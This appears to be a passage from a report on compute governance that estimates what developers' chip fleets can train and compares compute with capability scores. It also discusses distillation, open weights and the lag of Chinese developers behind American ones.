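To distinguish these cases, providers could give a neutral body each customer's chip-hours under a code that is the same at every provider. The body would add up the hours for each code and give the regulator only the totals above the threshold. The codes would have to be generated with a secret key, because the neutral body could otherwise work out customers' names from company registration numbers, which are public and easy to guess. Subsidiaries would also have to share their ultimate parent's code, or a laboratory that rented through four subsidiaries would look like four small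 customers.

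## From computing power to capability

Suppose an investigator had complete sales, rental and location records, and knew exactly how many chips a developer used and what it paid for them. The investigator would still have to work out what the developer could build with those chips and what it had already built.

### What a known number of chips could train

Take a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second on such a run, about 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The run then needs:

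10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A run of about 69 million H100-hours would cost $163 million at $2.35 an hour, the middle of the range for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish it in 29 days, and one with 10,000 chips in 289 days. Using 8-bit numbers might halve the chip-hours needed.

An investigator who saw only the $163 million bill could not identify this run. The same money would pay for ten runs of 10^25 operations, thousands of small experiments or serving users. Even if it all went to one run, the size of that run would be uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between operations and dollars for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. They assume that chips reach 15% to 35%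 of peak speed in the main phase of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, $163 million buys between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

The size of the fleet doesn't identify the run either. If OpenAI had used all of its estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, the run would have taken 40 hours, so knowing its chip count rules out very little. A chip count is more informative about small developers, since 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for the same run.

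To estimate the size of a real training run, researchers need evidence about the specific cluster and dates. Drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. These ranges give a total of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, so the total is uncertain by a factor of more than four even with a known site.

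### Research, final training and serving users

Most of a developer's computing power doesn't go into the training runs that produce its released models. According to documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, the company expected to spend $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on running its models. It also listed $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes the cost was spread over two years, which would make it $2 billion and bring the total to $6.8 billion. On that assumption, about 74% of the spending was for research and training and 26% was for serving users.

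The final runs for released models cost about $500 million, or 7% of the total. OpenAI spent the rest of its research and training money on trial runs, experiments, synthetic data and models it never released.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's cloud bill reached $16.3 billion in 2025 and was split roughly evenly between research and serving users. OpenAI's accounts fit this split fairly well. TechSpot reports that the company's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, probably mostly for running models. Epoch AI assumes a somewhat lower share for serving users, 40%, in the months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model.

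Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs accounted for 23% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A low reported training cost can therefore mislead, because it may cover only the final run. An anonymous source told CNBC that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, but CNBC could not verify the figure. If it covers only the final run and Moonshot divided its spending as the other two did, the model's total research compute cost was $20 million to $37 million.

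These shares greatly reduce what a fleet can be expected to train. At the speed in the example, 1.74 million H100e could complete about 220 runs of 10^26 operations in a year. If half the fleet serves users and final runs get a tenth of the rest, it could complete about 11. This estimate is still approximate because the shares measure spending, and chips tend to work more efficiently in a final run than in experiments.

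Developers can also differ in the share of their chips they use for research. According to Anthropic's prospectus, at least 66% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for training, research and internal use. If the same share applied to the estimated 1.19 million H100e it had at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 790,000 H100e for research, compared with 870,000 for OpenAI at a 50% share. Anthropic would then have had perhaps only a tenth less computing power for research than OpenAI, despite having about a third less in total.

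### Do the developers with the most chips have the best models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its own Intelligence Index, with 40% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The table compares both indexes with Epoch AI's estimates of computing power. The ECI column shows each developer's highest score from Epoch AI among models released by the end of July 2026. The last column shows each developer's rank among all developers on the Intelligence Index in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

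| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (H100e) | Best ECI score | Place on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April) | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February) | 7th |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June) | 1st |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 154.3 (Muse Spark 1.1, July) | 3rd |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 153.9 (Grok 4.5, July) | 4th |

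The developers rank in the same order on the ECI as they do by computing power, except that Anthropic comes first instead of third. The rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is weak evidence, because a random ordering of five developers would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. The scores of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are also too close together for their order to mean much.

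The Intelligence Index is much less correlated with computing power, at 0.2, mainly because Google ranks second of the five developers in computing power but last on the index. This may be partly because outsiders don't know how many chips DeepMind has. Timing also matters, because the record ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a few months between releases can move a developer several places. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, it was less than two points behind the record. Google has since released Gemini 4 models, which the September ranking may not reflect.

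The computing figures are also out of date. Anthropic's cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 80% of OpenAI's average quarterly spending for the year, if OpenAI spends the $50 billion it planned. SpaceX's chip fleet also grew quickly, though the company rented much of it out. In August, its Grok 4.6 scored about the same on the Intelligence Index as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

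Moonshot's score is harder to explain by timing. Its Kimi K3, released in July, scored 157.3 on the ECI, above Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI (2026) believes the five American developers in the table had more computing power than any others in 2025 and 2026, which would mean Moonshot outscored three of them with less computing power.

### Getting more from the same chips

Better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed falls by two thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.1 × 10^25, and 10,000 H100s could train it in 32 days instead of 289. A chip count that had seemed too small to matter would then be large enough, without the developer buying more chips.

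Z.ai's results show how far the cost of reaching a given capability can fall. Its GLM-5.1 scored 150.9 on the ECI in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Even if Z.ai's annual spending then tripled, it would have been about an eighth of OpenAI's 2024 figure. The reason for the difference is unclear, but better methods may have contributed. Z.ai also knew what had already worked for others, so it could skip experiments that a leading developer has to pay for.

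The price of running a model doesn't show how much computing power it took to train. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A task can become cheaper because the model writes fewer words, the seller accepts a lower margin or the chips improve. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, for example, serves up to 5.7 times as much output per megawatt as its GB300 system in Artificial Analysis's tests. A developer may even use more computing power in training, by training a small model for longer, to make it cheaper to run.

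A trained model can also do better with more computing time per question. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Software that gives a model tools or lets several copies work together can also add abilities, as can specialised data. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would. A military laboratory with secret data might therefore get more from an ordinary model than the laboratory's chip count suggests.

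These gains weaken the link between capability and training compute more than the link between capability and total compute. If longer reasoning improves answers, a company with a million chips can use it on more questions than a company with a thousand.

### Copying a model

A developer can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would have cost about $650,000 at $50 per million tokens, the price OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output. That is less than 0.5% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The computing power used to produce Claude's answers appears in Anthropic's accounts, so an estimate based on MiniMax's chips would omit it.

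Nobody knows how much distillation has helped. Denain and Wu expected that companies learning from the leaders would need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax's 23% fits that, but it drops to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's 12% is close to OpenAI's share. Three companies are too few to test the prediction.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so others can use the model without paying to train it. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion by March 2026, according to the newsletter Technically. Willison describes a developer running Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studio desktop computers, without any data-centre chips. The model produced about 15 tokens a second, so an answer of 3,500 tokens took nearly four minutes. That is fast enough for one patient user, but running thousands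 of copies at once still requires a large number of chips.

How much capability this gives away depends on how far open models trail closed ones:

- Epoch AI put the gap at four months in the first part of 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.
- Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

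The larger gap on private tests suggests that some open models' scores on public tests come partly from training on those tests. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own index.

Thieves could get a closed model without any lag. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the 658-gigabyte file for Kimi K2 Thinking in under an hour and a half. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret. Stealing one would not add to the thief's chip count until the thief began running it. The thief might not be able to build the next version, which also takes research staff and computing power.

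### Who gets there first

A model can be copied only after somebody else has built it, and computing power may still determine who builds it. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. All came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the three developers estimated to have the most computing power at the end of 2025. In November, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were again at the top.

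Chinese developers have followed some months behind American ones. Each lag below is the time between the release of the best Chinese model of its day and the release of the first American model with at least the same ECI score.

| Chinese model | Released | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
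| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Each lag is approximate. Kimi K3's score, for example, has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months.

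A shortage of chips is a plausible cause of the lag. ChinaTalk estimates that all of China has about 2.8 million H100e, only 1.6 times Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, and dozens of Chinese developers have to share it. But chips are probably not the only cause, because the lag hasn't grown steadily since late 2025 even though the American fleets have grown. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is surprised that closed models haven't pulled further ahead given their developers' advantage in computing power, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. He also thinks closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores, so the test results may understate the gap.

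According to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. This is partly because of quality, since developers complain that Huawei's software crashes often and lacks good documentation. But a company with plenty of Nvidia chips would have little need to reserve them, so the plan also suggests a shortage. Chinese buyers' willingness to pay about $3.3 million for a B300 server in December 2026 is stronger evidence that they want more computing power than they can get.

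Good models also help a company get more chips, because a successful model brings in the money to rent them. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, after sales of Claude had soared, it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Its present fleet of chips is therefore partly a result of its good models, and can't by itself explain how Anthropic built them.
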